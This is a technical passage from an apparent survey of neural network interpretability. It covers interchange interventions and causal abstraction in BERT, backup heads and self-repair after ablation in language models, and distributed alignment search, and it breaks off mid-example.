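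The researchers considered 36 places where BERT might store the variable, at three text positions in each of 12 layers. Linear probes recovered the variable with high accuracy and selectivity from 34 of them, so the probes did little to narrow the search. Swapping every pair of examples at every location would have taken too much compute, so the researchers tried a random sample of swaps and chose the most promising location, in the third layer above the substituted word of the second sentence. They then ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples.

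BERT did not match the algorithm on the whole dataset. The researchers therefore searched for groups of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. They calculated that if swaps affected the answer at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would be below $10^{-8}$. A more worrying alternative is that the swapped location did nothing at all. It would then pass every swap between examples with the same word relation, because the algorithm predicts no change for those, and would produce very large groups. But many swaps inside the groups changed BERT's answer as predicted, which is better evidence than the calculation about random effects.

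Still, the 98 examples make up less than 4 percent of the dataset and contain only 13 of its 69 more specific words. BERT may use this location for one part of its vocabulary and other locations for the rest. The search method could also have missed larger groups. The result supports only a claim about as strong as "partially embed", the phrase in the paper's title.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, moved on to sentences with several interacting parts, such as "every baker eats no bread". The algorithm for this task is a tree that compares matching words in the two sentences, then combines the results into relations between matching phrases and finally between the whole sentences. BERT scored 88.5 percent on a difficult test set and an LSTM scored 46.3 percent, although both had learned the training data almost perfectly.

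For each intermediate variable in the tree, the researchers made a version of the algorithm that kept only that variable. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran all one million ordered swaps at each candidate location. They linked two examples if the swaps in both directions gave the predicted answer, then looked for the largest set in which every example was linked to every other. The set also had to include at least one pair whose swap should change the answer.

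BERT matched the algorithm on a substantial set of examples for almost every variable, while the sets for the LSTM were much smaller. The relation between the two object phrases ("stale bread" and "bread", for instance) matched best in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence. Probes found the same relation at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few.

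Requiring only one answer-changing swap is lenient, because the algorithm could predict no change for most pairs in a large set. The contrast with the LSTM is more convincing, because both models were judged by the same criterion. The training data also helped BERT develop the structure that the researchers later found. It included extra examples that labelled the relations between matching phrases, and without these BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5 percent. BERT had therefore been trained to compute the intermediate relations, although these labels did not train it to reuse them when judging whole sentences.

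*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) aimed to improve the partial match. The hypothesis was that BERT would solve the task perfectly if training on interchange interventions taught it to represent the phrase relations fully.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

Fully matching sets are expensive to find, and their sizes are hard to compare across experiments. A simpler measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts:

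$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \big[\,\text{answer of } L_{b,\,Z \leftarrow Z(s)} \;=\; \text{answer of } H_{b,\,X \leftarrow X(s)}\,\big].$$

Here N is the number of swaps, and Z is the part of the network aligned with the variable X. If the base and source are always the same input, IIA is the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

An IIA of 1 is easy to interpret, but a lower value is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the swaps should have changed the answer. Suppose someone aligned $E_1$ with $h_1$ alone in the equality network. Of the 256 swaps, 176 would still match the prediction, for an IIA of 69 percent. But copying nothing would score 50 percent, because in half the swaps the source and the base agree on whether the first pair is equal, so the algorithm predicts no change. On the 128 swaps that should change the answer, $h_1$ scores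 50 percent and copying nothing scores zero.

### What the 2025 paper added

The 2025 journal version of *Causal Abstraction* turned this line of work into a general theory that treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. The researcher chooses a measure of how similar two high-level states are, a probability distribution over interventions, and a way of summarising the results, such as the average or the worst case. IIA is the special case that compares only the answers and takes the average. These choices can depend on the purpose. For example, a safety researcher may need a perfect match on some inputs but tolerate errors on others.

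Allowing imperfect matches also lets us describe a network as making mistakes. Suppose a network nearly implements the equality algorithm, but one unequal pair puts it in the state it normally enters for equal pairs. We would naturally say that the network misrepresents this pair. A model with a variable defined to count this pair as equal would fit perfectly, but Geiger and colleagues, in their paper on computational explanation, suggest that the simpler and less accurate model may sometimes explain more. If so, the fit to swaps cannot be the only basis for choosing a feature.

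The theory also covers variables that do not line up with groups of neurons. One of its examples is a small network that stores two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, in two units, but along axes tilted by 20 degrees:

$$y_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ + x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad y_2 = -x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ.$$

The output unit undoes the tilt, adds the two bits, and responds only if the sum is 2. In one example, the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0). If $y_1$ held $x_1$, copying it from the source to the base would make both bits 1 and the sum 2. The sum is instead about 1.77, so the output unit stays off. Rotating the axes back by 20 degrees solves the problem because it gives each bit its own coordinate.

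A rotation is one kind of translation, which is a reversible change to a new set of variables. *Causal Abstraction* defines modular features as variables, reached by a translation, on which interventions behave like ordinary hard interventions. Interventions on different variables can be applied in any order with the same result, and when two target the same variable, the later one overrides the earlier. Distributed alignment search, from 2023, learns a suitable rotation from swaps.

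Rotations are not always enough. In the second hidden layer of the equality network, no group of units plays the role of $E_1$. If both pairs are equal in the base, $k_1$ to $k_4$ are all zero. If both are unequal in the source, the values are (0, 0, 1, 1). Making the first pair unequal in the base should change the answer to "different". But copying any group of units from the source leaves $k_1$ and $k_2$ at zero, and only they can raise the output above zero.

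Rotating the four units first does not help either. After a rotation, a swap changes the sum that enters the last ReLU by an amount that depends linearly on the difference between source and base. Consider what two swaps into the base with p = q = 0 would have to do:

- A source with p = 1 and q = 0 must change the answer to "different", so it has to raise the sum by some amount a > 0.
- A source with p = 0 and q = 1 must leave the answer at "same", so the change b that it makes cannot be positive.

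Copying from the source with p = 1 and q = 0 into a base with p = 0 and q = 1 adds a − b to the sum, by linearity. Since a − b is positive and the sum was already 0.01, the answer stays "different". The algorithm predicts "same", because the first pair now counts as unequal too.

A nonlinear translation does work. Replace the four units with

$$\big(k_3,\; k_4,\; k_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(k_3 - k_4),\; k_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(k_4 - k_3)\big).$$

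The last two numbers are zero on every input. Swapping only the first number and translating back adjusts $k_1$ and $k_2$ to the new value of p, and every swap succeeds. This supports the decision in *Causal Abstraction* not to assume features are linear. The drawback is that the translation now performs a comparison of p and q that the network had performed itself. Without limits on such translations, nearly any network that solves a task would count as implementing nearly any algorithm for it.

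The paper's remaining contribution is a common description of other methods, each of which tests a high-level model with more or less detail:

| Method | High-level model it tests |
|---|---|
| Comparing inputs with outputs | Input → output |
| Mediation analysis, which asks how much of an input's effect passes through a part | Input → part → output |
| Ablation and concept erasure | Input and an on/off switch for the ablation → output |
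| Interchange interventions with a full algorithm | All the algorithm's variables and the functions between them |

The third row shows the limits of amnesic probing. Its high-level model has a binary variable for whether the experimenter has removed part-of-speech information, but no variable for the part of speech itself, with values such as noun and verb.

### What success on every swap shows

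Geiger and colleagues (2021) explain this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network computes x + y, stores the sum at some location, and then adds z. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, copying the value at that location from the source run into the base run should give 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the location also held information about z that later layers used, the 6 from the source could change the answer. Success on all pairs therefore shows that the location supplies x + y to the rest of the network and nothing else that affects the answer, even if a probe can decode z there.

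They contrast this with a network in which one hidden unit holds x + y but has an output weight of zero, and another unit computes the whole sum directly. Copying the first unit's value leaves the answer at 6.

Networks whose later layers work differently can pass all the same swaps. If the equality network computed only |p − q|, without the subtraction, it would pass the same swaps on inputs of 0 and 1. To tell the two networks apart, the experimenter would need more variables in the high-level model or other inputs.

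Swaps are also more limited than arbitrary interventions, because a swap can only give a part a value that it takes on some input. In Lorenz and Tull's terms, constructive abstraction requires the models to agree whatever values the experimenter puts into the aligned parts, while interchange abstraction requires agreement only for values that the low-level model itself produces. The values for different parts may come from different source inputs.

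Geiger and colleagues translate the equality network's hidden units by the rule that the first pair is equal if $h_1 = h_2$. The rule is right for (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the only states that occur, so the network passes every swap. But if an experimenter sets both units to 1, the rule gives "equal", while the later layers receive p = 2 and treat the pair as unequal. The network therefore fails as a constructive abstraction in Lorenz and Tull's sense. A different rule, that the pair is equal if $h_1 + h_2 = 0$, also handles (1, 1) correctly. Swaps alone can't show which rule is better, because both give the same results on every swap.

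The second rule also fails if the experimenter can set $h_1$ and $h_2$ to any number. With $h_1$ at 200, $h_2$ at 0 and an unequal second pair, the output is 199 − 198 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the answer is "different" even though both pairs count as unequal.

Part of the disagreement is about terms. *Causal Abstraction* lets the maps stay undefined for states that never occur, so swaps alone can show that a network satisfies the paper's version of constructive abstraction. This seems the better standard for explaining how a network handles ordinary inputs, since it would be odd to reject such an explanation because of what happens at $h_1 = 200$. But steering can push activations well outside their usual range, where success on swaps doesn't guarantee that the explanation still holds.

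Swaps can also put the network in a state that no input produces. Each copied value occurs on some input, but its combination with the original values may not. For example, copying $h_1$ alone from a run on (1, 0, 0, 0) into a run on (0, 1, 0, 0) makes both $h_1$ and $h_2$ equal to 1, which no input does.

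## Redundant parts and self-repair after ablation, from 2022

From 2022, researchers found parts of language models that looked important but whose removal had little effect on the output, because other parts compensated. This complicates the causal-role definition that ablation suggests, in which a feature is whatever changes the output when removed. That definition is simpler than one based on interchange interventions, which need a high-level causal model to predict what each swap should do.

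### When either of two parts is enough

Suppose two parts of a network, a and b, both equal 1 on some input, and the output is min(1, a + b). Setting only a to zero leaves the output at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, and so does setting only b to zero. Setting both to zero changes the output to 0. Testing one part at a time would therefore suggest that the output depends on neither a nor b, even though it depends only on these two parts. The equality network behaved this way on some inputs, where either $k_2$ or $k_3$ could carry a change to the answer.

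The table compares this case with the product ab, which needs both parts.

| Test of a, with a = b = 1 | min(1, a + b) | ab |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in output on removing a alone | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output on removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Fall due to a, averaged over both orders of removal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Original Halpern–Pearl definition | a is a cause | a is a cause |
| Modified Halpern–Pearl definition | a is part of a joint cause | a is a cause |
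| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1 |

Averaging over orders gives each part in the first column 1/2. Removing a first causes no drop, and removing b afterwards causes a drop of 1. The opposite order reverses these values. Neuron Shapley, a method from 2020, applies the same idea to neurons, averaging each one's effect over many sets of other neurons. The average gives redundant parts some credit, but it also gives 1/2 to each factor of the product, so it cannot distinguish redundant parts from parts that only work together.

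Philosophers call the case in the first column overdetermination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis defined causal dependence by what would have happened without the cause. Under this definition, the output depends on neither a nor b. Lewis thought such cases were poor tests of a theory because people have no clear judgement about them.

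Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead allowed hypothetical changes to other variables. *Causes and Explanations* (2013) applies their original definition to a forest fire that either of two lit matches could have started. If the second match had not been lit, the fire would have depended on the first, so the first is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) allows only freezing other variables at their actual values. For two redundant parts a and b, both at 1, freezing b does not make the output depend on a, so the cause is a and b together, and each is only part of it.

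*What caused what?* (2017) objects that this arguably reverses the logic, because it treats both parts together as the cause when either is enough, and a single part as the cause when both are needed. Halpern concedes that there is no convincing way to argue that a definition of causation is the right one, and that the best one can do is show that it is useful.

Degree of responsibility seems the most useful number in the table for describing a network, because it gives a redundant part some credit and still distinguishes the two columns. Chockler and Halpern introduced it in *Responsibility and Blame* with the example of an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's vote is decisive. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) gives each voter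 a responsibility of 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6. Here one other part has to be removed before part a matters, so part a has a responsibility of 1/2. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gets the same number from the modified definition by dividing 1 by the number of parts in the joint cause.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 Small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found redundancy in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. An attention head copies information from one position in the text to another. They studied how the model finishes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next word, and they subtracted the logit of the wrong name ("John" in this example) from that of the correct one ("Mary"). The difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored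 the correct name higher 99.3 percent of the time.

Three "name-mover" heads appeared to do the last step. They attended to "Mary" and copied it to the output. But when the researchers ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. The researchers then looked for heads that directly affected the output in the ablated model and called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers".

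These eight parts behaved in different ways before the ablation. Four closely resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, one mainly copied the first "John", and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses.

The discovery affected how Wang and colleagues judged their explanation, a circuit of 26 heads that reproduced 87 percent of the model's logit difference on its own. A circuit containing only a would reproduce min(1, a + b) perfectly, even though it omits b. They therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the whole model to agree after any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. The circuit with only a fails because removing a reduces its output to 0, while the full network's output stays at 1.

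Their own circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found disagreements of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. To count as part of the circuit, a head only had to matter after some other set of heads had been removed.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

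They distinguished two effects of changing a part Z from its natural value z to a replacement z′. Let Y be the logit of the word that the intact model ranks highest, and let M be all the other activations, with m their values in the intact run. Then

$$\text{total effect} = Y(do(Z = z')) - Y,$$
$$\text{direct effect} = Y(do(Z = z',\, M = m)) - Y.$$

The total effect of ablating Z includes how later parts respond to the change. The direct effect holds those parts fixed, so it measures only what Z itself adds to the output. McGrath and colleagues found that in most layers, ablation did less damage when later parts could respond than when they were held fixed. One would expect it to do at least as much, since the later parts lose an input they may need.

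They tested the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the correct word. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when its old ones were cut off. The MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each position separately, also compensated for ablations. Late MLPs often lowered the score of the top-ranked word, and they lowered it less when an earlier layer that raised it was ablated.

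A small equation shows how erasure differs from backup. Let the output be y = x + f(x), where f is a later part of the network and x is 1 in the intact network. If f(x) = −x, the later part erases x's contribution, and y is 0 with or without x. If f(x) is 0 when x = 1 and becomes 1 when x is set to 0, the later part is a backup, and y stays at 1. In both cases, removing x has a direct effect of −1 and a total effect of 0.

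In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. For layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of ablation explained 92 percent of the variance in the compensation. Almost all the compensation for that layer came from the MLPs, so it looks more like reduced erasure than a backup taking over.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, which philosophers distinguish from overdetermination. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it. Most people say that Suzy broke the bottle, even though Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later without her throw.

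Halpern's modified definition also counts Suzy's throw as a cause, because the bottle survives without it if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit. Measuring the direct effect applies the same test to a network. It holds a backup head at its inactive value, so the primary head counts as a cause and the dormant backup does not. The test does not help with min(1, a + b), because b is already active.

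Mueller suggests that ordinary ablation would find the primary part and miss the backup. But if the backup fully restores the output, ablating one part at a time finds neither.

### Partial and noisy repair

These studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues had ablated whole layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual heads in several families of models on ordinary training text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) They defined

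$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect of the head},$$

where the logit is that of the correct next token. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to that logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single clear mechanism, and described two mechanisms that contribute to it.

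One is LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model turns it into logits. Ablating a helpful head usually makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm divides it by a smaller number and amplifies what the other parts wrote. If S is the scaling factor before ablation and S′ the factor after it,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

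A small change in scale can offset much of a lost direct effect. With a logit of 15 and S/S′ = 1.02, losing a direct effect of 0.5 changes the logit by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so more than half the loss disappears even though no later part has changed what it writes. On the tokens where each head contributed most, LayerNorm made up for roughly 30 percent of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because a ratio to the direct effect can take extreme values, and they had to cap it between 0 and 100 percent.

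The other mechanism is anti-erasure. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net contribution is 0.3x. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons often produced much of this effect. In over 40 percent of the cases examined in Llama-7B, a single one of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10 percent of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible varied with the text. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 percent of tokens.

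Rushing and Nanda also cast doubt on the idea that backup heads are spares. On more general text, these heads sometimes move names in an intact model, and they also begin to do so when given the input that the name movers normally receive. One possible explanation is that several heads can respond to the same signal, and the earliest one both acts on it and removes it. This would not explain everything, since heads that perform some basic tasks, such as attending to the previous token, do not seem to have backups.

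### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair has a single explanation. They say the parts that seem to compensate for an ablation were already coupled to the ablated part and usually opposed it, and ablation removes that opposition. Comparing an intact model with an ablated one cannot test this, because two data points do not show whether a later part switched on after the ablation or had been responding in proportion to the ablated part all along. They therefore ablated the part by degrees.

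The researchers used four language models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models judged factual statements True or False, and every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's values with those it had on the partner statement removed 53 to 57 percent of the model's preference for the correct answer.

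Let a(x) be a core neuron's activation on one statement and a(x′) its activation on the partner. With m for their midpoint and Δ = a(x′) − a(x), the researchers set the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

The dose λ is 1 at the natural value, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the partner's value, so a dose of −1 is an ordinary interchange intervention. The dose of any replacement value v is λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ. If a neuron's activation is 5 on one statement and 1 on its partner, setting it to zero is a dose of −1.5, which goes beyond a full swap and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. If the values were 5 and −5, zero would be the midpoint. The same ablation can therefore have a different strength on each input, which is one reason the choice of replacement value matters.

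The researchers then measured the contribution of a later direction r, such as a neuron, while the core stayed at a given dose. To do this they replaced r's activation with its value on the partner statement, computed with the partner's core dosed in the same way, and recorded how far the preference for the correct answer fell. They found that the contribution approximately followed a straight line:

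$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what r contributes when the core is neutral, and the gain $\gamma_r$ is how much its contribution changes per unit of dose. They call r a relay if the gain is positive and a counterweight if it is negative.

For one counterweight in layer 38 of Gemma, the fitted values on true statements are −0.33 for own and −0.73 for gain. Its contribution is −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core is neutral, and +0.40 after a full swap. The neuron follows the same rule in all three cases, although someone who saw only the first and last values would think it had begun to compensate for the swap.

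Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had gains reliably different from zero (52 negative and 16 positive). Of the other 13, seven had gains near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The median error was 9 percent of the direction's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance, depending on the model.

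The count of 68 shows that most of the directions respond to the core, but it doesn't show that the response is linear. The predictions at intermediate doses are better evidence of that. They show a smooth response that a line approximates, though a quadratic curve fitted the same points about six times as closely. The smooth response still counts against a sudden switch, which would leave the contribution unchanged over part of the range.

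The gains also tended to be larger where the weights aligned the core's output direction more closely with what a later direction reads, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This fits the claim that the coupling exists before ablation, although the same alignment predicted the later direction's contribution in the intact model about equally well.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on Wang and colleagues' task in GPT-2 Small, using two name movers in layer 9 as the core. Seven of the known circuit's ten heads in later layers followed the law, all with negative gains. The largest gain by far, −0.89, was for a head known to lower the score of whatever word the model is about to predict. Five of the others were backup name movers, with gains between −0.02 and −0.13. Two more backup heads showed no measurable response. The tenth head's response was curved but became nearly straight once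 the researchers also controlled the dose of the head with the −0.89 gain.

These results come mainly from one task, measured at a single answer position. The researchers chose the directions in the four larger models because their weights promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other parts. The law also covers only doses between −1 and 1. The response levels off beyond a full swap, which ordinary ablations often exceed. When Ahmad and colleagues replaced one of the GPT-2 core heads with its average, the dose fell outside the tested range for 40 percent of prompt pairs.

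### One standing mechanism or several

The dose law connects several earlier findings. Rushing and Nanda's erasing neuron is a counterweight with no contribution of its own, and so is the GPT-2 head that lowers the score of likely words. The law may also explain some of the noise Rushing and Nanda reported. They replaced a head's output with its output on random text, and under the law each replacement would give a different dose.

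Ahmad and colleagues found that LayerNorm explained at most 4.5 percent of the response in the cases they checked, compared with the earlier estimate of about 30 percent. But they replaced one natural value with another, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as removal usually does, so LayerNorm may still be important in ordinary ablations.

A straight line also does not identify what the later part is doing. Take min(1, a + b) again, and suppose that both parts are 1 on an input and 0 on its partner. At dose λ, a equals (1 + λ)/2. Replacing b with 0 then lowers the output from 1 to (1 + λ)/2, so b's contribution is

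$$E_b(\lambda) = 1 - \frac{1+\lambda}{2} = \frac12 - \frac12\lambda.$$

The law holds exactly, with a negative gain, yet b never opposes a, and b's activation does not respond to a. b contributes more only because, when a contributes less, more of the effect is left for b to produce. The third name mover in GPT-2 may be an example. It is one of the seven heads with negative gains, but Wang and colleagues found that it pushes towards the correct name.

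A part can also fit the law and look dormant. With own = 0.7 and gain = −0.7, it contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.7 when the core is neutral. Ahmad and colleagues accept that they have not ruled out parts that truly activate only under ablation, but they have shown that much apparent rescue can come from couplings that are always present. This is a good reason to doubt reports of dormant backups based on a single ablation, although the same line can describe several different mechanisms.

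### Searching for backups

A perfectly dormant backup is indistinguishable from an irrelevant part if researchers only look at the intact model, since removing either one changes nothing. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that a model can contain such a pair with identical activations and gradients as well. Their method therefore removes a known set of primary parts S first. It scores every other part u by how much more its removal matters afterwards:

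$$\mathrm{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after } S) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ from the intact model}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change in the model's output. In min(1, a + b), removing b has an effect of 0 while a is present and 1 once a has gone, so b scores 1. An irrelevant part scores 0.

Gong and colleagues tested this on the name-moving task. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The method ranked the known backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers started with other sets of three heads whose removal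 did similar damage, the AUROC fell to 0.40, so the result depended on removing the name movers in particular.

The researchers also checked that the backups were responsible for the repair. After removing the name movers, they held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Doing the same with the eight heads that the method ranked highest lowered it by 0.90. This is strong evidence that these heads compensate, but it does not show how. The backups contributed 0.57 before the ablation, so as a group they were never fully dormant. Their response also grew as the researchers removed more of the name movers, as expected from a standing coupling.

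The evidence outside this task is weaker. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head in GPT-2 Small, the score's rank correlation with measured repair was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12.

This kind of search requires choosing which parts to remove first. In true overdetermination neither part stands out, and testing every combination is impossible in a large model. Mueller recommends also switching on parts that are normally off. If a and b are both 0, setting a to 1 raises min(1, a + b) to 1, which reveals a without any joint ablation. The same test fails on the product ab, where ordinary ablation succeeds, so the two tests complement each other.

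*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) combines both tests to sort connections into OR gates, AND gates and "adders", which sum their inputs. On the name-moving task, the OR gates usually joined functions in nearby layers, and the AND gates combined different functions.

Such methods do not find a backup for every circuit. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test on four models in which the researchers removed the connections they had identified as responsible for the concept of animacy, then searched again and found no compact replacement. The information could still be spread over many more connections, or a different task might reveal a backup.

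### Counting features when parts compensate

The table gives three small networks in which a starts at 1 and removing it does less damage than one might expect. In the network with a duplicate, b = 1 and y = min(1, a + b). In the other two, y = a + b. In the network with a backup, b is 0 while a = 1 and becomes 1 when a is removed. In the network with an opposing part, b = −0.7a.

| Fall in output | Duplicate | Dormant backup | Opposing part |
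|---|---|---|---|
| On removing a | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| On removing a with b held at its intact value | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| On removing b | 0 | 0 | −0.7 |
| On removing b after a | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A duplicate is a second copy of one feature. It makes more sense to say that the network represents one feature in two places, since later layers lose the information only when both copies are removed. Testing by single removal would find no feature, while counting parts would find two. But whether two parts are duplicates depends on the inputs. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help a model predict country names. The neurons might look interchangeable on a narrow set of questions but turn out to be two different features on a wider set.

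Exact duplicates may also be uncommon. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that when parts have similar effects, those effects usually add up, so removing any one part has some effect.

A dormant backup does not represent the feature on the input being tested, so an explanation of how the intact model handles that input can leave it out. The backup does belong in an explanation of what the model would do after damage or editing. It may also have its own role on other inputs, as the backup name movers do on more general text. Researchers therefore have to specify which inputs a list of features covers, as they do for unused information, and also which interventions. Otherwise two researchers could count different numbers of features in the same network without disagreeing about anything it does.

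An opposing part reads the feature and pushes the output the other way. Removing it strengthens the original effect, so it should not be counted as another copy. Wang and colleagues speculated that the heads that push against the correct name make the model less confident, which would limit the loss when it is wrong. An opposing part is evidence that later layers use the feature, even when removing the feature has a total effect close to zero.

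Ablation can therefore still support a causal-role definition, but the effect of removing a single part is not enough. The definition has to allow for also removing other parts or holding them fixed. The same is true when researchers divide a network's weights into parts instead of its activations.

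## Learned subspaces and whose effect they show, from 2023

An interchange intervention requires choosing which part of the activations to swap. Early studies mostly swapped whole activation vectors or groups of neurons, so they could miss a variable that a network stores along a direction mixing many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presented distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the directions whose swap best reproduces the predictions of a high-level causal model. DAS found structure that earlier searches had missed, but it also led to a puzzle, because swapping a few learned directions often changes the output more than swapping the entire activation vector that contains them.

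### Rotate, swap, rotate back

Let b be a layer's activations on the base input and s its activations on the source input, both written as columns. To look for a variable X of the high-level model, DAS repeats these steps over many pairs of inputs:

1. Multiply b and s by a rotation matrix R, which gives each a new set of coordinates. Each coordinate is a weighted combination of neurons.
2. Replace k of the coordinates of Rb with those of Rs.
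3. Rotate back with $R^{-1}$ and let the remaining layers compute an output.
4. Compare this output with the answer that the high-level model gives when X takes its source value, and adjust R to make that answer more likely.

With D for a diagonal matrix that has ones at the k chosen coordinates and zeros elsewhere, the patched state is

$$b' = R^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Rb + D\,Rs\big].$$

The network's weights stay fixed throughout, so only R changes. If k = 1, the swap moves the state along a single direction d of length 1:

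$$b' = b + \big(d\cdot(s-b)\big)\,d.$$

Geiger and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on the equality task, using random vectors as the objects. The networks solved it perfectly. Geiger and colleagues then tested whether the networks computed the two pairwise relations along the way. In the first hidden layer, DAS found subspaces for both relations with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of up to 1.00. A search through groups of neurons reached 0.60, and the neurons closest to a learned subspace reached 0.73. In the second layer, the best result was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The hand-built equality network has the same limitation, since no rotation of its second hidden layer isolates one relation.

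The researchers also tried to find a part of the learned subspace for the first relation that held the identity of the first object. They failed (IIA about 0.50), so the subspace apparently held the relation and not the objects. The result was different for BERT on the task with more general and more specific words. Swapping a subspace in layer 9 had the predicted effect every time for the relation between the two words, but that subspace split almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity (IIA 0.97 to 0.98). Copying both words also copies their relation, so the perfect score did not show that BERT had already computed the relation.

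Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many coordinates to swap. It gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 and gradually pushes the weights to one extreme or the other. Alpaca had to say whether a price lay between two limits, which it did correctly 85 percent of the time. The researchers compared four algorithms that would solve the task:

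| Variable sought in Alpaca | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation, about |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is above the lower limit | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the limits | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The pair of limits | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The better evidence for the first two algorithms comes from changing the task after training the rotation. A rotation trained with limits of 5.49 and 8.49 dollars worked just as well with limits of 2.51 and 5.51. Another still reached 0.83 when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". In a model with random weights, Boundless DAS reached 0.69, slightly more than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer, but its score fell to zero after every such change. A rotation of 4,096 dimensions has 16.8 million parameters, enough to fit some pattern even in a model that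 has learned nothing.

Surprisingly, the IIA of 0.90 in the table is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy of 0.85. Wu and colleagues explain that a swap can occasionally put the model in a better state than the one it reaches on its own.

### A dormant direction and a disconnected one

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a swap can have exactly the predicted effect without using the network's normal pathway. Their example takes a number x, computes three hidden units and combines them into one output:

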